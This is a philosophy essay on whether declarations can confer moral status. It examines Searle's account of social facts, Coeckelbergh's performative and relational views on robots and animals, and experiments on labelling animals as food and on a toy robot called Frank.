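# Can Moral Status Be Conferred by Words Alone?

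## What are moral status and declarations?

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Nearly everyone grants moral status to adult humans and denies it to gravel. People have long disagreed about embryos, patients who will never regain consciousness, livestock, trees and ecosystems, and more recently about robots. Most philosophers in these disputes ask what an entity must be like to qualify. A few have proposed instead that moral status may resemble marriage or money, which people create partly by saying the right things in the right setting. On that proposal, a community could confer moral status by declaring it, and it is hard to see at first why it couldn't confer moral status on gravel.

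The proposal draws on the philosophy of language, especially the American philosopher John Searle's account of how talk creates social facts. Whether the proposal works depends on what moral status is and what a declaration can do.

### Mattering for one's own sake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if people have some moral reason, however slight, not to make it suffer, for its own sake and regardless of the effects on anyone else. An earlier version of the entry included wronging in the definition, so that someone who acts unjustifiably against the animal's interests both does wrong and wrongs the animal. An act can be wrong without wronging the thing it damages. A man who burns down his neighbour's fence does wrong, but he wrongs the neighbour, not the fence. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare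 they produce, can do without the idea of wronging. For them, an entity has moral status if its pleasures and pains should be counted when working out which action is best.

The philosopher David DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, gives a weaker and a stronger definition of moral status. In the weaker version, X has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and have them for X's sake. The stronger version explains "sake" in terms of interests and so has three conditions: X has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and those obligations respond to X's interests. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, also move from the weaker version to the stronger one and call the move plausible. It may well be, but anyone who accepts the stronger version has already agreed that a thing without interests cannot have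 moral status, so no declaration could give it to gravel. The weaker version is fairer to argue from because it leaves the matter open, or nearly so, though anyone who claims moral status for gravel still has to explain what acting for its sake would be.

Moral status is easily confused with legal status, social standing and usefulness. A legislature can give a company legal status, with the power to own land and sue its debtors, but few people think the company itself can be wronged, apart from its shareholders, staff or creditors. Laws that made enslaved people property fixed their legal status but did not determine what others owed them morally. A celebrity has more social standing than a hermit, but torturing the hermit is no less wrong. DeGrazia gives the example of tormenting a cat for fun. The harm to the cat is enough to make this wrong, whether or not the cat catches mice or has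 an owner who would be upset.

Sometimes people have good reason to treat a thing as if it had moral status when it has none. Kant argued against cruelty to animals because it might breed habits that lead people to mistreat human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a reason is for the sake of the human beings. When people owe a thing protection only because it matters to others, as they might with a family heirloom, it has at most derived moral status.

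The encyclopedia entry also requires that the reasons that make up moral status be impartial. For example, a parent has at least two reasons not to kill his child. One comes from being the child's parent and applies to him in particular. The other comes from the child's moral status and applies to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian with no ties to the family or the species.

### The property view

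The usual way to decide who has moral status is to look for a feature that brings it along. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, reject this procedure but set it out clearly, in three steps that Coeckelbergh first gave in 2012. Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them, is the most familiar candidate for the feature. With sentience filled in, the argument runs:

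1. Sentience is sufficient for moral status.
2. This cat is sentient.
3. So this cat has moral status.

Step 1 is a moral claim, step 2 is a claim about a cat, and the conclusion follows from them. Other philosophers use a different property, such as being alive or, in Kant's case, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning. An argument of this form can only show that something has moral status. To show that a toaster lacks it, one needs the further premise that nothing without the property has moral status. A philosopher could accept all three steps about the cat and still reject that premise, because they think trees have moral status for some other reason.

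DeGrazia also argues that sentience is both sufficient and necessary for moral status. It is sufficient because a being with good and bad experiences has a welfare, and so interests, and giving those interests no weight would be a kind of bigotry. It is necessary because without sentience there are no interests to count. A car needs oil to run and a painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, but neither experiences what happens to it. DeGrazia takes "pleasant" and "unpleasant" broadly. On his account, a robot with no bodily sensations would be sentient if it minded getting a child to school late, but a conscious robot that minded nothing would not be. He admits that he cannot prove that every being with interests has moral status, but he thinks it unreasonable to deny it.

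Both premises face difficulties. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) points to one in step 1: sentience comes in degrees, so a defender has to say how much is enough, and why that much. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh ask how anyone knows that a given class of entities deserves moral status, and how anyone knows that a particular entity has the qualifying property. These are fair questions, and nobody has a good answer to the second for robots. But they are questions about knowledge. A lobster may be sentient, and may have moral status because of it, even if people are unsure of both.

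### Intrinsic and relational properties

Sentience looks like an intrinsic property, one that a thing has in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) contrasts mass, which a body has purely because of the way it is, with weight, which it has because of the way it interacts with the world. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic ones. By this test, pain seems intrinsic, since a perfect duplicate of a cat in pain would presumably be in pain too. Being an uncle is extrinsic, because an uncle's duplicate may have no nieces or nephews. Being money is also extrinsic, because a privately made copy of a twenty-euro note is a forgery even if it is perfect.

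Some relational properties are intrinsic, although writers on ethics often use "relational" and "intrinsic" as opposites. Having longer legs than arms, for example, depends on a relation between a person's own parts, so an exact duplicate of that person would have the same property. In arguments about moral status, the relations that matter are those to things outside the entity, above all to other people.

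The property view does not require an intrinsic property. Some philosophers base full moral status on membership of the human species or on being somebody's child, and both are relational. The encyclopedia's entry on moral status reports an objection to views based on special ties: they seem to explain only why those who share the tie have reason not to harm the individual. The Martian does not share it and so would be free to kill the baby, which means these views account for a special obligation but not for moral status.

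A thing can gain an extrinsic property without itself changing. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, but the real change was in Socrates. The philosopher P. T. Geach called a change like Xanthippe's a "mere Cambridge" change. If a declaration could give a robot moral status, the robot would gain it much as Xanthippe became a widow, without any change to its circuits.

### Fitting words to the world, and the world to words

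The modern idea that people can use speech to act as well as to describe comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). His examples include "I do" at a wedding, "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" as a bottle is smashed against the stem, a line in a will that leaves a watch to a brother, and a bet of sixpence that it will rain tomorrow. In the appropriate circumstances, to utter such a sentence is to do the thing. Austin wrote of the bridegroom's "I do": "I am not reporting on a marriage: I am indulging in it." He called these utterances performatives and held that they are neither true nor false.

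Searle turned the observation into a theory, using an example from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but Searle explained in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) that mistakes are corrected differently in each case. If the man bought pork chops and the detective wrote "bacon", the detective can cross out the word and write "pork chops". If the man's wife tells him he should have bought bacon, changing his list won't fix the mistake. Searle called this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective's words have to match the world, whereas the shopper has to make the world match the words on his list.

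Assertions work like the detective's list. A speaker who asserts that the cat is on the mat commits herself to this already being true, and she is mistaken if it isn't. Orders and promises work like the shopper's list, since they succeed when somebody acts to make the world match them. Apologies and thanks assume that the match already exists. When I apologise for stepping on your foot, I take it as given that I did step on it.

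Declarations have both directions of fit at once. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle explains that a chair who says "the meeting is adjourned" makes it true that the meeting is adjourned by representing it as adjourned. He insists that this is a single act, not an order and a statement side by side. A declaration is a speech act that makes its own content true when it succeeds. To succeed, it needs the right setting and often the right speaker, so a wedding guest who shouts "I pronounce you married" does not marry the couple.

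A sentence's grammar does not always show which kind of act a speaker is performing. American banknotes carry the sentence "This note is legal tender for all debts, public and private." It reads like a report, and a visitor could use it to report that fact to a friend. On Searle's account, however, the officials who print it are making a declaration, because they make the note legal tender by representing it as legal tender. "Robots have moral status" also reads like a report, so its wording cannot settle what someone who says it is doing.

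### How paper becomes money

Searle asks how a world of physical particles can contain money, governments and marriages. He begins by contrasting a penknife with a twenty-euro note. The penknife cuts because of its physical structure, and it would cut just as well if everyone forgot what knives were for. The note has purchasing power only because people collectively accept that it has a certain standing.

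The acceptance has to be collective. One shopper can't turn bottle tops into currency by deciding that they are. Searle writes the general form of what people accept as "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is a piece of paper that a particular authority has issued, Y is twenty euros, and C is the range of places and occasions where people accept euros. Once X has the status Y, people can use it in ways they couldn't use mere paper, such as to settle a restaurant bill. Searle calls a function that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status a "status function".

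The status brings rights and duties. The holder of the note may pay with it, anyone he pays twenty euros he owes must treat the debt as settled, and everyone is forbidden to print more. Searle calls these deontic powers, after the Greek word for duty, and holds that every status function creates some. They give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they feel like doing. In his example, someone who has promised to give a lecture has a reason to get up that morning even if he wants to stay in bed.

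The formula can apply to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, making the promise counts as entering a contract, and entering a certain kind of contract counts as getting married. Once a status function exists, people maintain it by continuing to talk and act as if it held. Searle suggests this is why the Russian revolutionaries cared so much about everyone saying "comrade".

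Moral status resembles money in large part because both bring obligations. The resemblance is harder to maintain for the context C. A twenty-euro note puts a duty on a creditor in Lisbon, but not on people who have never heard of euros. If the encyclopedia is right about impartial reasons, moral status puts duties on everyone, including the Martian. Anyone who wants to model moral status on money will have to account for this difference in C.

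### Sally and the corporation

Searle gave up his original view that a status function always needs a standing rule of the form "X counts as Y in C". Suppose a group of people get into the habit of saying that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. Nobody has elected Sally, and there is no rule about who becomes the boss, but they give her a status function by treating her as the boss. Searle guesses that institutions may start this way. This case is encouraging for anyone who hopes to create moral status by declaration, because a community that wanted to give robots moral status would not first need a rule that lets it.

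He also dropped the requirement of a physical X. When people set up a limited company, they create a corporation without giving that status to a building or a group of persons, and its directors and shareholders then get their own powers from it. Similarly, most money now exists only as records in a bank's computers. This matters to the argument because a corporation has no body whose features could count for or against it, whereas a banknote's physical features play some part, since it has to be portable and hard to forge.

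Searle concludes that declarations, or representations with the same double direction of fit, create all of institutional reality apart from language itself. Savas Tsohatzidis doubts this in a review of Searle's *Making the Social World* (2010). He argues that rules alone do not create the facts they provide for, since a community can have a clear procedure for divorce and no divorces. He also argues that many institutional facts need more than speech. For example, nobody can go on strike merely by saying "I go on strike".

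His other, deeper objection is that a declaration is supposed to make something so just by representing it as so, yet Searle also requires the community to accept the result. If that acceptance is necessary, the speaker's words alone do not make it so. Searle can reply that acceptance is itself a way of representing something as so, which fits Sally's case. But on that reply, the power comes from what the group goes on doing, and any single utterance looks more like a proposal.

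### What depends on minds, and what depends on opinion

The question of whether moral status is subjective, like money, or objective, like mountains, is ambiguous, because "objective" has two senses. Searle distinguishes them in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), applying one to claims and the other to things. A claim is epistemically objective if its truth does not depend on the opinion of whoever makes it. "This is a twenty-euro note" is epistemically objective, since a tourist who takes the note for a bus ticket is wrong. "Twenty-euro notes are prettier than tens" is epistemically subjective. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists independently of any mind, as a mountain does, and ontologically subjective if it exists only because some mind experiences it or takes a certain attitude to it. Money is ontologically subjective, but many claims about it are epistemically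 objective.

Searle also distinguishes observer-independent features from observer-relative ones. An observer-independent feature, such as the mass of a mountain, is one that a thing has regardless of what anyone believes or says about it. Being money is observer-relative, since a piece of paper is money only in relation to people who treat it as money.

Pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only when somebody feels it. It is also observer-independent. A toothache hurts whether or not the dentist believes in it, and it would still hurt if everyone declared the patient well.

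| | How it exists | Does it depend on what observers accept? | Can claims about it be epistemically objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mountain | Ontologically objective | No | Yes |
| A pain | Ontologically subjective | No | Yes |
| Money | Ontologically subjective | Yes | Yes |

Moral status could have to do with minds without depending on what people accept, as money does. Pain has to do with minds, but accepting that somebody else's tooth has stopped hurting does not stop the pain. Torturing a child wrongs the child whatever the torturer thinks, but this does not rule out that people set up moral status. People set up debt, and a bankrupt who thinks his debts are imaginary is still mistaken.

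## Who holds that words create moral status, and what does the evidence show?

In 2023 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed the performative view, on which speech acts and other acts create moral status. He thinks people may set it up much as they set up debt. He starts with ordinary talk, in which someone who says that animals deserve consideration because they can suffer seems to be describing them. On the usual understanding, the description is true of every sentient animal, whether farmed or kept as a pet, no matter who gives it. The word "ascribe" is then misleading, because to ascribe moral status to a cat is only to acknowledge what the cat already has. Coeckelbergh asks what follows if people who say such things are performing an act as well as, or instead of, describing animals.

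### Austin, Searle and Butler

Coeckelbergh takes from Austin the distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and the effect she has by saying it. A guest who says "it's cold in here" may be asking her host to shut the window, and if he shuts it, that is an effect of her asking. Coeckelbergh's own example is the sentence "refugees have human rights". He thinks a person who says this is granting refugees rights and trying to get other people to recognise those rights and protect the refugees, more than she is describing them.

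Urging people to respect rights, however, does not require the power to create them. Someone who believes that refugees had these rights all along has good reason to urge border guards to respect them, and Coeckelbergh accepts that his opponents can agree with him this far. His opponents dispute that words grant the rights, and Austin's distinction does not show that words do so.

Coeckelbergh draws on Searle to suggest that moral status is a social fact, which people create by what he calls moral status declarations. His main case is the written declarations of human rights and the ceremonies that went with them. Once people had declared the rights, they could appeal to them when somebody was mistreated. Human rights fit his account well in that there are documents with dates and signatories. But the American Declaration of Independence, which he quotes, calls its truths "self-evident",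 and people who call a truth self-evident don't usually mean that they made it true by declaring it.

The third source is the American philosopher Judith Butler, who argued in 1988 that people create gender by repeatedly behaving in gendered ways, with gestures as well as words, rather than expressing a fixed identity. Coeckelbergh concludes from this that people can also create moral status by acts other than speech, such as protests. He adds that people have to perform human rights again and again, for particular people in particular situations. Likewise, he says an animal's moral status means very little if nobody repeats the relevant acts where someone is abusing that animal.

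Butler's emphasis on repetition fits badly with Searle's account of money. Searle also thinks people have to maintain institutions, but only by keeping up the general practice. A banknote lost behind a sofa for years is still money because people go on using notes of that kind. If moral status works like this, a dog whose owner beats it in a locked shed keeps its status as long as society goes on treating dogs as having it. If people instead have to perform each animal's status in each situation, that dog has none, even though it most needs that status. Coeckelbergh's remark that the status "means very little" could fit either view. The status plainly does the dog no good, but one can say so without holding the performative view.

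Coeckelbergh also thinks the view explains why arguments about robots become so heated. In 2021 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson criticised him and a co-author on Twitter for writing of the "citizenship" of a robot called Sophia instead of its "honorary citizenship". If the status of robots were a matter of fact, Coeckelbergh argues, people would investigate the relevant properties and correct one another calmly. But people also lose their tempers over factual questions about vaccines and the climate, because a lot depends on the answers. Bryson may well have been trying to change how others talk about robots, as he says, but she may have done so because she thought what they were saying was false.

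### The strong version and the weak version

Coeckelbergh distinguishes two versions of his view. According to the strong version, declaring that an entity has moral status makes it a social fact that it does. This version also holds that moral status, like morality as a whole, consists entirely of social facts that people create through speech and other performances. In his words, there is "no wall between the moral and the social".

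According to the weak version, people establish moral status socially through performance. It does not follow that moral status consists only in performance, and Coeckelbergh adds that people who hold the weak version deny that it does. They think performance belongs to the social domain and does not settle what people really owe to refugees or cats.

Suppose a village has always treated its donkeys as tools, but after years of campaigning, people there start to speak and act as if donkeys matter for their own sake. On both the strong and weak versions, the donkeys gain a new social standing. On the strong version, nobody in the village could have wronged a donkey before the change, while on the weak version, people may have wronged donkeys every day and noticed only because of the campaign.

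The two versions contradict each other. Coeckelbergh describes a position between them, which he gets by reading Nietzsche in a Kantian way. On this view, there may be moral truth about who matters, but people have no direct access to it and have to make do with their performances. The position leaves open whether such truth exists, whereas on the strong version there is none, and on the weak version there is. Coeckelbergh defends the strong version against objections, including the charge that it leads to relativism, but he states his conclusion conditionally. He firmly recommends at least the weak version.

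### Does the weak version slide into the strong one?

He finds the weak version tempting but doubts that anyone can hold it consistently. He argues that people cannot know moral status independently of language and other performances. They know of human rights, for example, through what people say and do about them. He asks why this should matter only to a description of how people behave, and not to morality itself. Nobody can step outside language to check where the social part stops and the moral part starts, so the defender of the weak version has no way to limit the role of performance and ends up accepting the strong version.

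This argument infers what moral status is from how people know about it, which requires a further premise connecting the two. For example, people know about dinosaurs only through fossils and what palaeontologists say, but palaeontologists did not create dinosaurs by describing them.

Coeckelbergh takes from Nietzsche the idea that language stands between people and everything they know. If this is why words create moral status, they create it only in the sense in which they create dinosaurs. Most defenders of the property view would be content for the moral status of cats to be as real as dinosaurs are. To say anything special about moral status, Coeckelbergh needs a reason to treat it differently from dinosaurs.

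Coeckelbergh might reply that dinosaurs differ from moral status because they left the fossils, and so help to explain why people talk about them. Perhaps upbringing, sympathy and law account for everything people say about who matters, in which case there is no need to suppose that moral status lies behind it. I would not dismiss this argument, and philosophers have long used versions of it against moral facts in general. But it differs from the argument Coeckelbergh gives, because it does not depend on language being people's only access to what they talk about. Defenders of the property view can also answer that when someone kicks a cat, the cat's pain is part of the reason people object.

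The slide has a further problem. If nobody can know anything about a moral reality beyond performance, then nobody can know the strong version's claim that no such reality exists. The premise therefore counts equally against the strong version and the weak one, whose defenders say there is more to moral status than performance. If it supports anything, it supports the agnostic position between them.

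Coeckelbergh's second argument answers a defender of the weak version who might say that some sentences, such as "all humans really have these rights", simply state moral truths. He replies that whoever says this is trying to make opponents act differently, so she is performing too. That is true, but a driver who shouts "the bridge is down" is also trying to make others act differently, and his shout isn't what makes the sentence true. Nearly every assertion affects its hearers, but only a declaration makes its own content true, so a sentence about rights isn't a declaration just because it affects people.

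None of this refutes the strong version, but it means that someone can accept everything Coeckelbergh says about how people talk and campaign without having to accept that version.

### The relational approach

The performative view is one form of a wider position that Coeckelbergh shares with the American philosopher David Gunkel, which they call the relational approach. They hold that an entity's moral status depends on how it stands in relation to us and how we decide to respond to it. They think the property view has the order backwards, because people first treat something as mattering and then "find" in it the properties they give as their reason.

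Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reached this view in different ways. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when one person faces another and has to respond, before either knows what the other is. Levinas had human beings in mind, but Gunkel asks whether animals and machines could also be others in this sense. Coeckelbergh is more interested in how language, society and technology shape a person's view of an entity before she asks about its moral status. A farming industry that defines pigs as raw material, for example, makes it hard to see a pig as an individual.

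The claim about order could be about psychology or about what moral status is, and the two come apart. Imagine a juror who decides from a man's face that he is guilty and only then looks for evidence. The juror has done things in the wrong order, but whether the man committed the crime does not depend on the order in which the juror did them. In the same way, people may well decide who matters first and look for reasons later, and still be right or wrong about who matters. (Critics also object that relations themselves depend on properties, which is a separate question.)

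The relational approach does not by itself imply that declarations can confer moral status. In a talk from before the performative view appeared, the philosopher Miriam Gorr classed Coeckelbergh's account with two others as response-dependence views. *How We Respond to Robots and Whether It Matters Morally* (Gorr 2022) explains that these accounts focus on human responses to robots instead of on the robots' capacities. A joke, for example, is funny because of how people react to it, but a comedian can't make it funny by declaring that it is. Moral status could also depend on human responses and be just as hard to confer by declaration.

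Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, wrote that who belongs to the moral community "cannot simply be declared or agreed upon" and "has to grow". He was correcting Gunkel, who had written of deciding whom to include. Coeckelbergh thought philosophers tend to overestimate how far they can steer this process with words, because people's relations with a robot also depend on bodies, habits and machinery. He described elderly people who stroke and talk to Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, and treat it like a pet even though they usually know it is a machine.

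This earlier work also casts doubt on the premise of the slide. In 2013 Coeckelbergh argued that people know the entities they live with largely by dealing with them, and seldom put this knowledge into words. If so, language is not their only access to moral status. The 2023 version allows for this by adding "other acts" to speech, but that makes it less clear what remains of the idea that words create moral status.

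Butler's idea of repetition offers the best way to reconcile the two accounts. If moral status takes countless acts by many people over a long time, it is fair to say that it grows, but no single utterance confers it, and "declaration" is an odd name for the process. One conflict remains, because in 2023 Coeckelbergh made moral status depend partly on agreement, though ten years earlier he had denied that people could simply agree on it.

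### Persons and recognition

Catherine Mills, whom Coeckelbergh cites, had already applied similar ideas to human beings in *The performativity of personhood* (2013), which discusses infanticide and the word "person". Some philosophers defend killing newborns because, they argue, a newborn is not yet a person. Mills points out that both sides of such debates generally treat "person" as a descriptive word, so that calling something a person is true or false depending on its characteristics. She thinks this hides an important part of how people use the word. Calling a newborn a person may bring it into the group, just as saying "I promise" binds the speaker.

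"Person" suits Mills's purpose because it can mean a being with certain mental abilities, a bearer of legal rights, or someone who counts. Parents who name a baby and talk to it are not reporting on its mental abilities, and they would not stop if they learned that a pig has more. But someone could agree with Mills about what the parents are doing and still ask whether the baby would have mattered if no one had named it or talked to it.

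The same question divides philosophers of recognition, who study what people do when they acknowledge one another as persons. Some hold that recognition responds to value that is already there, so refusing it to somebody is a failure to respond properly. Others hold that recognition creates the status. In 2002 Arto Laitinen argued that the two views can be combined, because recognition can respond to value and also be a precondition of being a person. A child, for example, may become able to speak, make plans and hold others to account only because adults treated her as someone who would. Their recognition then helps create these abilities by changing her, whereas speaking warmly to a toaster does not change it in this way.

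### An animal described as food

The weak version is a claim about how people behave, so experiments can test part of it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh themselves call for studies of how people construct moral status. If words matter as Coeckelbergh supposes, describing the same creature differently should change how much people care about it. It also matters whether the description changes their concern directly or by first changing what they believe the creature can feel.

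*The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011) reports the most useful experiment. The researchers paid eighty Americans to take part in an online study about "distant nations". They chose an animal that the participants were unlikely to have views on, Bennett's tree kangaroo, and told them that it was unique to Papua New Guinea, which none of them reported having visited. Each participant read one of four descriptions.

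| Description | How the animals die | Do local people eat them? | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 21 |
| Accidental death | Storms knock them out of trees | Not mentioned | 19 |
| Collected meat | Storms knock them out of trees | Yes | 19 |
| Hunted meat | Local people hunt them | Yes | 21 |

The four descriptions separate being food from what usually goes with it, being dead and being killed by people. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if someone harmed it and how much it deserved moral treatment.

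People who read that the animal was food thought it less able to suffer. Whether local people hunted the animals or picked them up from the ground made no detectable difference, and death in a storm did not lower the ratings of an animal that nobody ate. The effect on moral concern was weaker. Readers of the food descriptions gave somewhat lower ratings for moral treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.097).

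Bratanova and colleagues then tested whether the description had lowered moral concern by lowering perceived suffering, using standardised coefficients (0 means no relation). The food description went with lower perceived suffering (−0.40), and higher perceived suffering went with more moral concern (0.51). Multiplying the two gives about −0.21, which accounts for all of the description's overall effect on moral concern (−0.19). With perceived suffering held constant, the description made almost no difference (0.02). So the description seems to have lowered moral concern by changing what people thought the animal could feel.

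Each participant gave both ratings in one sitting, so the analysis cannot prove which judgement came first. The relational approach suggests the reverse order, in which people lower the animal's standing and then decide that it feels less. The published coefficients fit this order less well, because when the same kind of analysis is run in reverse, only about a fifth of the description's effect on perceived suffering passes through moral concern. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from eighty people and one question for each judgement.

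It is also somewhat unclear what counts as the label here. Participants read that people eat tree kangaroos and how local cooks keep the meat tender, but they did not hear anyone declare that the animals were food. This information about a practice may have drawn their attention to the meat and away from the animal. The food descriptions also did not make tree kangaroos any less sensitive to pain. If that sensitivity is what matters morally, the people who read those descriptions had only become worse judges of it.

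An earlier experiment gives the relational approach more support. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) asked people to eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then to judge a cow. Those who ate beef granted the cow less moral status and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general. Eating beef also reduced the mental states they ascribed to the cow, but only indirectly. They seem to have changed their moral judgement first and then their beliefs about the cow's mind. Unlike the people who read about Papua New Guinea, they had just eaten beef and so had something to excuse. People with such a motive may decide on moral status first and find the properties to justify it afterwards, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think everyone does. However, the experiment did not test whether labels or declarations have this effect.

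A more recent survey of many more kinds of animal, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues' *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern Towards a Broad Range*, found that vegans and vegetarians credited most kinds with greater mental capacities than omnivores did. We would expect this if beliefs about minds and moral concern go together. The survey can't show which produces the other, because the researchers compared people who already had different diets and did not assign them descriptions of the animals.

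### A robot called Frank

Words can change how people treat a robot even when there is little reason to think they change beliefs about whether it feels. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) gave 101 people a mallet, told them to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks like an insect, and timed how long each person hesitated. Some participants had first read a story that called the robot Frank and said he was friendly and easily distracted, liked red and had recently played with some other bugs. Others had read that "this object" had been around the laboratory for a few months, got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. In each group, some people had watched the robot move and some had seen it only at rest.

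People who read about Frank hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 seconds for those who read about the object and 3.5 seconds for those who read no story. Both stories increased hesitation, though the effects were only narrowly significant, and the two stories did not differ significantly from each other. Calling the robot "Frank" and "he" had no more effect than describing it as an object with a past, so the result does not support the view that names and pronouns confer standing. With only 16 to 18 people in each of the six conditions, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the name, but it found no sign of one.

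The stories made people wait longer mainly when they had seen the robot only at rest. In that group, people with a story waited 6.5 seconds and those without one waited 2.6. Among people who had watched the robot move, the figures were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people after what they had read, weakening the stories' effect.

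The researchers did not ask what participants believed the robot could feel, so the experiment cannot show whether the stories worked through such beliefs. On an empathy questionnaire, people who scored high on compassion for others hesitated longer (6.4 seconds against 3.6), which the researchers took as evidence that participants felt for the robot and were not just reluctant to break something valuable. This supports their interpretation, but a compassionate person might also have felt sorry for the robot's owner. One participant reported sympathy with the robot ("him") because they had both been at the laboratory for a few months. A person can have that kind of reason without thinking a toy can feel pain. The same seems true of the robot seal owners Coeckelbergh described.

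So there is good reason to accept the modest part of the weak version, that what people say about a creature changes how others regard and treat it. There is much less evidence that people confer moral status by declaring it, since none of these researchers had anyone declare that an entity has moral status. An experimenter could test this more directly by telling all readers how much pain an unfamiliar animal feels, then telling half of them that the local people have formally declared that it matters for its own sake. If that half cared more about the animal than the other half did but rated its pain the same, the declaration would have changed their concern without changing what they thought the animal could feel.

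## If declarations suffice for moral status, do an entity's properties stop mattering?

If Coeckelbergh is right that people create moral status by declaring it, then it seems to follow, as Gorr pointed out in 2024, that moral status is independent of "particular properties or other epistemically objective features", and that people could give it to anything or anyone. A defender of the property view will take this as a good reason to reject the performative view, since even a toaster could have moral status. Someone who wants rights for robots may be pleased, because nobody would have to find out whether a robot feels anything. Both assume that the whole conclusion follows, but only part of it does.

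### The missing premise

Here is the argument in steps:

1. If a community successfully declares that an entity has moral status, the entity has moral status.
2. A community can successfully declare this of any entity, whatever the entity is like.
3. So any entity can have moral status, whatever it is like.
4. So an entity does not need to be sentient, or to have any other particular property, in order to have moral status.

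Gorr's sentence leaves out step 2, and the argument fails without it. Marriage illustrates the problem. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, her words are enough to marry them. But she can't marry a woman to an object, or to a man who already has a wife, because the law lets only certain pairs marry.

Declarations of moral status might likewise succeed only for sentient things. Step 1 would then be true, and step 4 could be false. Even a defender of the property view could accept step 1, since no declaration would succeed for a thing that didn't already have moral status. Step 1 is hardly controversial until someone explains what a declaration needs to succeed.

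The best reason to believe step 2 comes from money and corporations. If people can create a company that has no physical form, an entity's physical make-up seems to be no obstacle to giving it a status. But many statuses require their holders to do something. If a club elected a stone as its treasurer, the stone would hold the office but couldn't keep the accounts. Moral status seems easier to hold because it comes with no duties. A newborn baby has it without doing anything, and others only need to be able to treat the baby well or badly.

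It is harder to say what would count as treating gravel badly. If a village declared that nobody may crush gravel, and the villagers obeyed, they would have a duty about gravel, but not necessarily for the gravel's sake. Anyone who uses DeGrazia's stronger definition will reject step 2, since gravel has no interests. Even under his weaker definition, the villagers would have to explain how crushing is bad for the gravel and not just upsetting to them.

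Gunkel and Coeckelbergh report Henrik Sætra's objection to the relational approach, which raises a different doubt about step 2. Sætra argues that how people relate to a thing depends on its properties, so the relational approach is really a form of the property view. His point also applies to declarations, because they need people to accept them. People readily accept that dogs count because dogs yelp when someone hurts them. Perhaps no community would ever accept a declaration that gravel counts, because gravel shows no sign of being hurt.

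But that would explain why people accept a declaration, which need not be what gives a thing its status. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because of how it looks, but its looks don't make it genuine, since a good forgery looks the same. People have also revered stones and rivers, so it would be rash to claim that no community could accept a particular kind of thing as having moral status.

Coeckelbergh sets a limit on what people can declare. He thinks a claim about moral status will have little effect unless it makes sense in the community where someone makes it. Someone who announced in Vienna that gravel has moral status would only puzzle people. But this limit depends on what the listeners already believe, and other listeners might accept the claim. So Coeckelbergh can say that some declarations are very unlikely to succeed, but he has not made their success depend on the entity's properties.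 He seems committed to step 2 or something close to it.

### Why "epistemically objective" is the wrong term

Gorr's phrase "epistemically objective features" needs correcting before anyone can assess the conclusion. In Searle's vocabulary, claims about declared statuses are epistemically objective, as claims about money are. Suppose a town has declared that a certain toaster has moral status, and everyone there accepts it. If the performative view is right, a visitor who says the toaster has no moral status there is mistaken. The town's declaration is also an epistemically objective fact, since anyone can look it up in the minutes. Taken literally, then, Gorr's phrase would make moral status independent of whether anyone had declared it, which is the opposite of the performative view.

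Gorr needs the term "observer-independent", which fits sentience as well as mass and being alive. "Ontologically objective" would be too narrow, because it excludes pain, which the argument has to cover. Some relations, such as having had a human mother, are also observer-independent.

With this correction, the conclusion is that a thing can have moral status regardless of its observer-independent features. Gorr's criticisms of Coeckelbergh do not depend on the slip, but her wording could mislead a reader into thinking that a status people have declared is always a matter of opinion.

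### What follows and what doesn't

If steps 1 and 2 are true, no intrinsic property is necessary for moral status. Exact duplicates could also differ in status. Suppose there are two identical toasters, one in the town hall and one in somebody's kitchen. The town declares that the one in the town hall matters for its own sake, and nobody says anything about the other. Assuming that an ordinary toaster has no moral status until somebody declares that it does, only the toaster in the town hall has it.

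Some versions of the property view have a similar consequence. If a baby has moral status because it is the child of human parents, then a perfect copy of the baby made by a machine would not have it. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to object to every view that bases moral status on an extrinsic property, not just Coeckelbergh's.

It does not follow that properties are never sufficient. A garden may be wet because somebody ran the sprinkler, but rain can still wet a garden. If a declaration is enough to give a toaster moral status, sentience may still be enough to give it to a dog that nobody has ever made a declaration about. To rule this out, one has to add that declarations are also necessary:

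5. Nothing has moral status unless a community has declared that it does.

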